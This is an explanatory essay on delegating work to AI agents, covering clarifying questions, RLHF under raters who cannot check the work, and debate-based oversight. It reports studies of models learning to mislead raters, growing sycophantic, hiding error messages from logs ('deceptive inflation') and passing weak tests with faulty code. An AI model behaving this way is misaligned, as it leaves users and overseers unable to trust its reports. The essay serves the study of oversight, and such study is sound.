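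In one of their examples, a person makes two items, and a robot then uses her choice to decide what to make in larger numbers. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, slightly more than one of each, which is worth 1. But if she makes two staples, the robot will make 90 staples, worth 45.90, whereas if she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each shows the robot that she values the two almost equally, so she should do that, for a total of 51 instead of 46.92.

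*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, applies the same thinking to written instructions. The agent does not take the stated reward as the final word. It asks what the designer might have wanted, given that she wrote this reward with certain settings in mind:

P(want | request, setting) ∝ P(request | want, setting) × P(want)

Suppose a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses dirt and grass, and the robot later comes across lava. She hadn't pictured any places with lava, so she would have written the same reward whatever she thought of it. The robot therefore can't infer her view of lava from the reward, and a cautious robot will go around the lava. Similarly, if a music school owner pictured parents logging in but never an attacker, her agent should not conclude that she doesn't mind attackers.

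This is one of the better answers to unawareness because the delegator doesn't need to know what she left out. But the agent must know roughly what she had in mind and have some idea of how bad lava might be. Both methods also assume that she wants something definite, and the cooperative version assumes that she knows what it is. If she cannot tell a good result from a bad one, she cannot reliably teach the agent what she wants.

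### Whether models ask, and whether it helps

Early experiments with language models were encouraging. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 asked people which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what counts as a valid email address, then predicted each person's judgements on new cases. It often predicted these better after asking questions than when people wrote their own instructions or labelled examples. Participants also found answering questions less effort, and said the questions raised considerations they had not anticipated. But this was a favourable test, because people know their own taste in articles.

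Models have to detect that something is missing before they can ask about it. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI planners for robots would hold back from instructions they should not carry out as given. The researchers generated 6,069 flawed instructions from 1,250 photographs of real scenes. Some were ambiguous, like a request to move "the wooden block" when there were several. Others depended on unknown tastes, like a request for the speaker's favourite drink, or were impossible. A model passed if it expressed uncertainty or asked for clarification instead of producing a plan.

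The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back on only 39.0% of the instructions, and a Gemini model built for robots held back on 16.5%. Better prompting raised the robot model's rate to 93.6%, so it could evidently recognise most of the problems but did not act on them by default. Every instruction in this benchmark called for holding back, so a robot that refused to do anything would score 100%, even though a useful assistant also has to know when to go ahead.

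Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested whether asking questions helps models identify a person's unstated goals. They built 500 planning problems in five settings, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. In each problem, an imaginary person had several goals but had given the agent only some of them, partly because of false beliefs about the starting situation. They gave the model the goals the agent had been given, the real starting situation, the one the person believed in, and the plan the person expected the agent to follow. The model had to list all the person's goals and no others.

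In the first experiment, the models only had to give the list, and none asked a question. In the second, Sikes and Sreedharan told them to ask questions first, and another language model that knew the true goals answered in the person's place. The table shows the share of problems for which the list was exactly right, for the two models that completed most of the problems.

| Setting | Gemma, without questions | Gemma, with questions | Qwen, without questions | Qwen, with questions |
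|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Childsnack | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellite | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Questions helped a great deal with stacking blocks but hardly at all elsewhere, and Qwen did worse with them in four of the five settings. One reason is that the models read too much into the answers. The share of Qwen's lists containing goals the person did not have rose from 11% without questions to 36% with them. The simulated person also sometimes mixed false statements into otherwise correct answers.

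The experiment used small open models, and the strongest systems would probably ask better questions and use the answers better. It still illustrates the danger of overrating answers. The test was also easier than real delegation in one respect, because the simulated person had a complete list of its goals, which few real delegators have.

### How people brief an agent

People who use AI agents every day have learned not to expect questions from them. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals at Google to choose a project that would take several months and write two briefs for it, one for a human colleague and one for an AI system. They had 20 minutes to write each brief.

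The briefs for AI averaged 346 words, compared with 175 for people. The participants told colleagues the purpose and left them room to explore, but they told the AI what to produce, which sources to consult and when it had to stop and report. A designer who wanted to explore a new product told the AI to check in at least once a day with what it had learned, where it was stuck and what it would do next. The participants expected a colleague to work out unstated requirements, but they expected an AI to pick one interpretation and go straight ahead with it. One engineer feared that an AI told to "use a database" would choose a powerful one that was very hard to maintain.

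No AI system carried out the briefs, so the study shows only what the participants believed about AI in 2025. The participants were also experts on their own projects, and all of them said afterwards that their briefs felt complete. This is weak evidence that the briefs were complete, since people don't notice that a requirement is missing if they have never thought of it.

The participants wanted an assistant that would question their goals at the start and push back on unclear requests. But questions take up the user's time and attention. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people who were new to AI agents use two commercial ones, Operator and Manus, for tasks such as planning a holiday or making slides. Most managed the tasks, which were deliberately simple, but they struggled with the amount of communication the agents produced and with having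 to trust the agents before seeing evidence that they were reliable. The burden of communication is part of c(q) in the formula, and it grows when an agent asks about trivial matters.

### Questions the delegator cannot understand

If an agent asked the owner of the music school whether to enable row-level security on the lessons table, she could only guess. If it instead told her that, without this setting, a stranger could download every child's address, and asked whether that was acceptable, she would answer at once and almost certainly correctly.

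By working out the consequences, the agent can ask her about outcomes, which she can often judge, instead of means, which she cannot. This is probably the most useful thing an agent can do for someone who doesn't know the field, but it depends on the agent predicting the consequences correctly and choosing the right ones to mention. The agent could also truthfully tell her that the setting makes the app harder to build, and she might then decline it. A seller with an interest in the answer can steer a customer this way without lying.

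Sometimes people need some background to understand the consequences of a choice. The agent could give the tenant in Osaka a short lesson on Japanese verbs, then show her three versions of her letter and ask which one she would send to a friend. If she gets it right, her answer about the landlord deserves more weight. The time this takes is hard to justify for one letter, but easier if she will live there for years. A patient can't learn enough medicine in an afternoon to choose between two chemotherapy drugs, but a doctor can explain that one is more likely to damage the nerves in her hands and ask whether she plays the piano.

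### Preferences that the question creates

The value-of-information formula assumes that the delegator's preference exists before anyone asks about it. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found good evidence against this in 1971. They offered people pairs of bets like these, which have nearly the same average payoff:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, worth $3.95 on average;
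- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, worth $3.94 on average.

When people chose between two bets, they often took the safer one, yet they often put a higher price on the riskier one. In one experiment, 127 of 173 participants (73%) reversed their preference for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. A common explanation is that people focus more on the dollar amounts when naming a price and more on the odds when choosing. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that the effect came from careless experiments, but reported in 1979 that it persisted under their controls.

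Slovic later argued that people often construct their preferences while answering a question, rather than recalling ones they already have. If so, an agent that asks the owner to choose between two fee schemes and an agent that asks what she would pay for each could reach opposite conclusions about which she prefers, even if both recorded her answers correctly. Asking her more questions of either kind would not show which conclusion was right.

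The delegator's answers can still be useful. The two bets were almost equally good, so it mattered little which one people preferred. Someone choosing between $4 and $400 will give the same ranking however the experimenter asks. The way of asking matters more when the options are hard to compare, such as a quick repair and good relations with a landlord. In those cases, an agent can ask in more than one way and tell the delegator if her answers conflict.

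It can also give her something real to react to. Petridis and colleagues propose that agents produce rough drafts early, so that users can discover what they want before the main work begins. They cite earlier research which found that people who hire crowds of online workers often understood their own needs only after seeing the first failed attempts. Her preferences will be better informed if she has seen a prototype than if she has only imagined the app, but the prototype can also fix her attention on whatever the agent happened to build first. Making two quite different drafts would reduce that risk but take twice the work.

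### Questions nobody thinks to ask

Many of the delegator's blind spots are easy to fix, because asking her about a possibility can make her aware of it, as with the divorced parents. An agent that knows the field well can raise most of the standard problems this way. This is the best reason to think a delegator's ignorance is less of an obstacle than it appears.

Requirements that neither the owner nor the agent thinks of are harder to handle. The agent estimates a question's value using only the possibilities on its own list, so it will give a low value to any question about a possibility that isn't there. Suppose the owner fails to mention 30% of the requirements that matter, and the agent fails to raise 10%. If these omissions are independent, both miss a given requirement 3% of the time. For a job with 20 such requirements, the chance that they both miss at least one is 1 − 0.97^20,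 or about 46%. This is far better than either would do alone, but the true figure depends on whether they tend to overlook the same things.

Facts about the delegator's own situation are especially likely to be missed, because the delegator forgets to mention them and the agent doesn't think to ask. At this school, for example, one grandmother might pay for three cousins in different families and expect a single bill. The owner may have handled this by hand for years and no longer think of it as a rule, and the agent's general knowledge of music schools gives it no reason to ask about her. Open questions, such as whether any families have unusual arrangements, give the owner a chance to remember.

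A trial run is more reliable because nobody has to guess what to ask. Petridis and colleagues suggest that an agent first run through the whole task quickly to expose hidden constraints. If the agent ran last term's bookings through a prototype, it would list the grandmother as three unpaid accounts, and the owner would see the mistake at once. The same trial would not reveal that strangers can read the database, since every bill would still be correct.

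## Training a model on the approval of people who cannot check its work

Developers can't write down what a good answer looks like for every request an AI assistant might get, so they ask people to rate sample answers and then train the model to produce answers that would earn high ratings. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), and the ratings serve as the specification. Raters have to recognise a good result, but they don't have to describe one or do the task themselves.

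### From choices to a reward

Earlier methods learned goals from demonstrations, so someone had to be able to do the task reasonably well. Tallinn and Ngo, in *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates*, point out that learning from ratings does not require this. People cannot easily steer a simulated robot through a backflip, for example, but they can tell which of two attempts looks more like one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had non-experts repeatedly choose between two short clips of an AI's behaviour. Their systems learned Atari games and robot movements from feedback on less than 1% of what the AI did, and new behaviours took about an hour of human time.

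For a language model, the process has four steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A person chooses the better one.
3. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict such choices by giving each answer a score r.
4. They train the first model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour.

In step 3, the usual formula is

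P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores predict an even split, a lead of 1 predicts that A wins 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 predicts 88%. In step 4, the ideal result of training is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(βr),

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Nothing in either formula refers to whether an answer is correct. Correctness matters only as far as it affects what raters choose.

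### When most answers are wrong

Suppose raters approve every right answer and 20% of wrong ones. If half of the model's answers are right, 83% of the approved ones are right. If only 5% are right, as on a very hard task, only 21% of the approved ones are. The same arithmetic applies to a delegator who keeps asking until an answer passes her check, but in training the harm extends beyond a single task because the model learns from the answers raters approved. If it also learns to make wrong answers more convincing, an even smaller share of the approved answers will be right.

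| Share of answers that are right | Right among approved, if 20% of wrong answers pass | Right among approved, if 40% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 71% |
| 20% | 56% | 38% |
| 5% | 21% | 12% |

Comparing answers in pairs helps only if at least one answer in the pair is worth choosing. A quarter of random pairs contain two wrong answers when half of all answers are right, and 90% do when only 5% are right. A rater may still see that one wrong answer is closer to the truth, but otherwise the rater's choice shows only which mistake is harder to spot.

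In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike expects RLHF to start failing because AI systems keep taking on harder tasks while people's ability to judge the work reliably stays the same. He proposes having other AI systems help the raters.

### More convincing, but no more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this problem. The tasks had a known *ground truth*, meaning a correct answer established independently of the model and the raters. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage several thousand words long and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

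Thirty-five experienced readers rated answers for the reading task and had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience rated programs, had ten minutes for each one, and could run their own tests. Both groups judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgements. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general chatbot preferences.

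| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before → after | All judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Raters approved more of the models' answers after training, although the answers were only slightly more likely to be correct. On the reading task, the original model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong options were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more believable. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that raters struggled to read, so they relied on a few simple tests, which faulty programs often passed.

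Even before RLHF, these raters approved over 40% of the wrong reading answers, not much better than tossing a coin. This is unsurprising, since they had three minutes and a long passage to check. In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, rather than for human approval, because they had noticed that raters wrote about two simple tests per program. That experiment shows the effect of optimising against a weak test, so it is only indirect evidence about human approval.

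In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and concluded that "major bugs" had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no support for the original claim. According to a commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen maintained that the setup was realistic.

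Chandna and colleagues call their evidence incomplete because they re-ran only one setting and did not repeat the study with human raters. They do not deny that RLHF gives models an incentive to mislead, but they question how much ordinary training leads models to do so. The table's percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much a commercial assistant misleads its users.

### Flattery

Other evidence shows more clearly that raters' weaknesses affect the model. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis of one of Anthropic's datasets, which found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively flattering.

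Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes such a bias grow. Suppose users state a false belief, and the original model agrees with them 30% of the time and corrects them otherwise. Raters choose the agreeable answer over the correction 62% of the time, so the reward model scores it 0.5 higher. The formula for step 4 then predicts that the trained model will agree 41% of the time if β is 1, and 76% if training is harder and β is 4, even though the raters' preference is the same.

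Agreement can grow even if agreeable answers score lower on average, because a few with extremely high scores come to dominate as training favours high scores more strongly. But training changes little if the original model almost never agrees with false beliefs, since it only changes how often the model gives answers it already gives. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, reward models often favoured agreement, and the models' behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement just large enough to stop it from rising. Developers can do this because they know flattery is a problem and can detect it.

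*One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that reward models still favour long, flattering and overconfident answers, and the styles of particular models. A simple correction that needed few labelled examples reduced the biases that came from superficial correlations, but it did not work well on more complex biases. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a test of advice to shoppers, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured, including unverified claims and statements that are true but leave a false impression.

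In *RLHS* (2025), raters judge a model's advice only after seeing a simulation of what happens when someone follows it. Training on these later judgements served users' real goals better and kept their satisfaction high. This should work well for advice that people can judge once they have tried it, like a restaurant recommendation. It can't do much for credence goods, whose quality buyers can't judge even after using them, and it depends on the simulation being accurate.

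### Raters who see only the log

Raters may also understand the work but see only part of it. When an AI agent installs software, for example, they may see a log of messages but not the state of the computer. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what RLHF teaches a model in this situation. In their analysis, raters infer what probably happened from what they can see, then choose the run that seems better. Training therefore favours the behaviour that looks best to the raters.

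In one of their examples, an agent can hide error messages from the log. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation succeeds half the time and that a success is worth 6 to the user. A failure with visible errors is worth −3, and one with hidden errors is worth −4 because it is harder to repair. A rater who sees a blank log thinks there is a 25% chance that the agent hid a failure and a 75% chance that it never tried, which would be worth 0. The rater therefore values a hidden failure at −1 on average, which is better than the −3 for a visible failure.

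| What the agent does | True average value | Average value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves errors visible | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Hides errors | 1.0 | 2.5 |

RLHF would therefore teach the agent to hide its errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, meaning that the agent looks better to raters than the truly best policy would, and that they overestimate its performance by more. With these numbers, hiding errors raises the agent's rating unless raters are at least 75% sure that a blank log means a hidden failure.

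Suspicious raters cause a different problem. In another example, a successful installation prints no message, and raters who distrust the silence give it a lower rating. The agent learns to print long, detailed logs that the user would rather not have. This is *overjustification*, in which the agent does worse work in order to correct the raters' underestimate of it. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard he worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

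Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these distortions must occur whenever the policy that looks best is worse than the truly best policy but looks better than it. The theorem assumes that each state of the world always produces the same observation, that rating data is unlimited, and that raters choose according to the formula in step 3, applied to their beliefs. Real raters are less consistent, and Lang and colleagues do not expect that inconsistency to improve matters.

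If developers knew exactly what raters believed on seeing each log, they could try to correct for what raters cannot see. This works for the second example but not always for the first. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so developers cannot learn from ratings how much raters would mind the difference. Similarly, the music school owner can rate every screen of her app without ever indicating that she cares who else can read her database.

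### Optimising what the ratings cover

Raters who overlook something they value leave the model with an incomplete proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a theorem about how bad this can get. They describe the world by a list of attributes, all of which the delegator values, and give the agent an objective that mentions only some of them. The theorem relies on these assumptions:

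- The delegator always wants more of every attribute, but they compete for limited resources, so none can rise forever unless another falls.
- Any change to the world, taken far enough, leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than any level of value she might name (the technical condition is compactness).
- At least one attribute missing from the objective can fall very low.
- The agent keeps going until its objective is as high as it can get.

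Under these conditions, the agent eventually pushes her welfare below any level she names, provided the missing attribute can fall far enough. This holds whatever state the world starts in and whichever attributes she included.

Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its total value is the sum of its scores for advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four scores can total at most 100. Suppose the scores start at 3, 3, 6.4 and 6.4, for a total of 18.8, and the objective includes only the first two. Optimisation at first moves resources from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement until all four scores are 5, which raises the total to 20. But the agent continues until revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and the other two are 0. The total is then only 14.1, although the objective has risen throughout,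 from 6 to 14.1. The total falls no further if scores cannot go below zero, but the theorem also covers attributes that can fall much further.

RLHF doesn't fully match this model. Developers penalise large changes to the language model and stop training early, whereas the theorem describes what happens when optimisation continues indefinitely. The agent in the theorem also gives no weight to anything its objective omits, while a language model has learned a great deal about human values from text. However, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to agents that care about all the same attributes as people, and finds conditions under which optimising their objective is still catastrophic.

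Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. If the agent can hold constant every attribute the objective omits, any gain on a suitable objective is a real gain. Alternatively, the delegator can keep updating the objective to cover whatever currently matters most to her, which guarantees improvement if the agent wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for her to respond. Combining the two remedies can reach the best possible state. But to update the objective, she has to see how the world has changed, including the attributes she omitted, and a person who cannot check the work may not be able to see this.

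### Learning more than the labels contain

All this assumes that a model trained on flawed judgements will learn the flaws. Sometimes it doesn't. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had a small AI model stand in for the human rater. They trained this "teacher" on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger "student" on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct labels. Their measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*:

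PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the score of the strong model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

Student models nearly always outperformed the weaker models that taught them. On 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 taught by a model at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap between its teacher's performance and its own performance when trained on correct answers. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest teachers recovered almost none of the gap. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is the task that reward models perform.

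A student model can outdo its teacher because it doesn't learn the task from the teacher's labels alone. A model that can write complicated code probably already has some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to show the model that this is what it should judge, and a teacher who is often wrong can still provide labels that do so.

Whether this works depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong. If the errors are random, no simple rule predicts them, and the student does best by learning the truth, which agrees with 80% of the labels. But if the errors arise because the teacher approves exactly those answers that sound confident, a student that learns the same rule will agree with 100% of the labels. Training then favours copying the teacher, unless the teacher's rule is harder to learn than the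 truth. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reviews theoretical work that supports this explanation, in which students surpass teachers whose mistakes they cannot fit.

Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did. But when the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data, as it began to fit the teacher's errors. With unlimited data, the student would presumably match the teacher exactly. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) likewise concludes that developers should avoid training too long and need a reasonably accurate teacher whose confidence matches its accuracy.

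One remedy is to reward the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the labels. On the language benchmarks, this raised the typical PGR for the widest gap from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It helped less or did harm on some other tasks. It could also do little for a student whose own first guess is wrong.

Human teachers may be harder to outdo than small models. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they can probably predict human mistakes very well, which makes those mistakes easy to copy. The experiments were also easier than the real problem because the student had already read what people wrote about similar tasks. It may be harder to draw out knowledge that no person has expressed. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) finds that weak teachers become less consistent on data unlike their training data, and describes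 a method in which the student learns how much weight to give each of several teachers.

The method has since improved a great deal in small experiments, but not yet in commercial training. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, report that two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chatbot preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. AI agents trying to improve on this reached 0.97, on models with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. The agents could score their predictions against the correct labels as often as they liked, but developers won't have such labels for work that nobody can check. When the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0 with its production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The idea used the strong model's own preferences to correct the labels, and on this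 data those preferences were too weak. The team suspects that a better way of asking the model, such as letting it reason before choosing, might reveal clearer preferences.

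## Deciding with advisers who know more

*Deception Chess* describes a November 2023 game in which Alex, a weak chess player, played a computer with advice from three stronger players. Two of them were secretly trying to make him lose. The third, who organised the game and wrote the account, was honest. The game was a small model of a person relying on more knowledgeable AI systems that may be lying. The organiser roughly estimated Alex's rating at 800 to 900, the advisers' at 1500 to 1600, and the computer's at 1200 to 1300. Alex won, but afterwards he said he was 70% confident that one of the hostile advisers was the honest one.

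Alex won because he judged the moves rather than the advisers. He asked whether each suggestion would leave him better off than the alternatives, and he gave extra weight to moves that all three advisers supported. He recognised many good moves that he would not have found himself. Someone who can judge each piece of advice doesn't need to know who is honest. If the advice had become too hard to judge, Alex would have needed to know, and he would probably have trusted the wrong person.

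Alex was also lucky with one of the hostile advisers. When the honest adviser recommended a bold queen move, this adviser talked Alex out of it by making up a worry that the queen would get trapped. Computer analysis later showed that the queen could have been trapped, so the lie may have saved the game. The same adviser had planned to be almost entirely honest at first and betray Alex later, but Alex's computer opponent played so badly that the adviser never got the chance.

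A single win with such a small gap in skill is weak evidence. Under the standard rating formula, a player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(gap/400)), where the gap is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. Against a computer rated 400 points above him, Alex would score about 9% alone, while an adviser rated 300 points above the computer would score about 85%. The advice very likely helped, but measuring how much the lies hurt his results would take many games. Advisers far above his level could also suggest moves whose purpose he couldn't see at all.

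In a second game, the player was new to chess, the advisers were considerably stronger, and he lost. He was unsure of chess notation and at least once moved a different pawn from the one his advisers had suggested. Later, short of time, he took a rook although the honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder, and he lost his queen on the next move. After the game, the organiser told him that there were two liars, and he identified both. Alex, by contrast, had won despite trusting the wrong adviser.

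People disagreed about whether the confusion had spoiled the test. One commenter thought the experiment should measure the effects of confusion, because good advisers ought to anticipate a beginner's mistakes. Another replied that someone who keeps misreading the notation would lose even with three honest advisers. A game with only honest advisers would have helped to settle this, but nobody played one. The honest adviser also had trouble discussing anything more than a move or two ahead, so had to rely on general principles, which the liars could invoke just as easily.

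In science, the gap between experts and outsiders can be much larger. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote to be hard to answer with a search engine. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled people from other fields got 34% right, despite having full access to the web and spending over half an hour per question on average. Experts got 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised afterwards. Blind guessing would give 25%, so if people either know an answer or guess blindly, the outsiders knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%. The outsiders could look up facts, but they had nobody to tell them which facts mattered or to challenge their reasoning.

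### Letting two AI systems argue

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed giving a person two AI advisers that compete for her approval:

1. Both agents see the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent said the most useful true things.
4. The winner earns a reward and the loser an equal penalty, and training on many such games improves both.

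Suppose the judge asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which the judge prefers. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may have thought of neither point. She doesn't have to hear everything else that could be said about the two places, because the debate follows one line of argument until it reaches something she can judge. Irving and colleagues' central claim is that in such a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

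They used complexity theory to show how much a judge might gain. A judge who can only do quick computations can settle problems in P by herself, and problems in NP if one agent supplies a certificate. With two agents, she can settle questions of the form

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that Alice can make some statement x about question q such that the judge H still accepts it whatever Bob replies. Each extra turn adds another layer. If the number of turns can grow in step with the length of the problem, debate can settle anything in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Most experts believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

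For example, suppose Alice claims there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She has to divide her total between the numbers below 500 and the rest. The true counts are 95 and 73, so at least one of her figures is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about ten rounds, they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add each pair of figures and test whether that last number is prime. Nobody could test every number of up to 100 digits, but a debate about how many of them are prime would take only about 330 rounds.

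The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The judge is always right about the final statement.
- The debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. In the example, Bob must know which half is wrong.
- One debater's gain is always the other's loss, so they have no reason to collude.
- The question has a definite answer, which the judge could in principle reach through steps she can check.

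Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, because human judges are less reliable than algorithms. People tend to accept arguments that fit what they already believe, and they may lose track of a long debate even if they could check each step. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) adds two open questions. One is whether lying is still harder than refuting a lie when statements are not easy to check. The other is whether people can judge debaters who are much better than them at persuasion and deception.

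### An error neither side can locate

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when people tried out debate on physics problems, dishonest debaters could often build an argument so complicated that nobody could find its fatal error. Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but does not reveal its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater says that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but might have to factor the number to say which. A judge could learn to distrust this trick, but in the physics debates, dishonest arguments were much harder to tell apart from honest ones.

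Suppose an argument has 200 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. A judge who checks one step at random has a 0.5% chance of finding the error. She would almost always find a correct step, as she would in a sound argument, so she can barely tell the two arguments apart. To have a 95% chance of finding the error, she would have to check 190 steps, which defeats the purpose of the debate.

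Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust only arguments that are short enough to check for errors or robust enough to hold up despite a few. They think this excludes many important decisions. An expert can be justified in feeling 90% sure of something without being able to prove it to a layperson step by step, because the expert relies on concepts and experience the layperson lacks. Polanyi's cyclist would likewise lose a debate about how she keeps her balance, because she can do it but can't explain it.

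One way to avoid the problem is to make the debaters write out the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) gives protocols of this kind in which an honest debater can win without impossibly long computations. For a large program, the debaters would have to document why every piece of the code works.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the opponent's job. Alice, the *prover*, divides her claim into a few smaller ones. Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely each smaller claim is to be true and how these probabilities are related, but doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks Bob got wrong, says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and divides that claim in turn. A person judges the last and simplest claim. In each round, Alice gains if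 she was right about the direction of Bob's error and loses if she was wrong.

Suppose Alice divides her argument into four claims, and she and Bob both know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob gives each claim a 75% chance of being true, but says her conclusion fails because one of them is false. If Alice bets that any one claim is likelier to be true than he says, she gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 otherwise. Her average gain is zero, so she can't benefit from hiding a flaw that she can't find herself.

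The weakness of this method is that Bob can also assign low probabilities to the claims in an honest argument. Alice can still win only if her argument is *stable*, meaning that if each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong, for some small number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be overturned to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. But if an argument has 100 steps and all of them must hold, a 1% chance of error in each could add up to certain failure, so ρ is 100. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct.

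An honest Alice is guaranteed an average payoff of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the debate. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is 1/4,096, on a scale from −1 to 1. Training would have to be sensitive to an advantage that small. The first version of the main theorem also used a faulty definition of stability, which members of the team later found and corrected.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) summarizes the protocol. In a comment on it, Barnes was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Guan and Hou trained agents to play prover and estimator in an early trial, reported in *When Debate Fails* (2026). The agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the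 theory and what agents can learn from them in training. However, their models had only one billion parameters and sometimes failed to state a valid probability, so the trial is weak evidence about larger models.

### How well judges do

To test these methods, researchers need questions that the judge cannot answer but somebody else can. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called *sandwiching*, which uses a model that is more capable than ordinary people at some task but less reliable than experts. Non-experts try to get good work out of the model without expert help, and experts then score the result.

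Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using known answers in place of the experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a model that often made mistakes. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about stories of around 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult.

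| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
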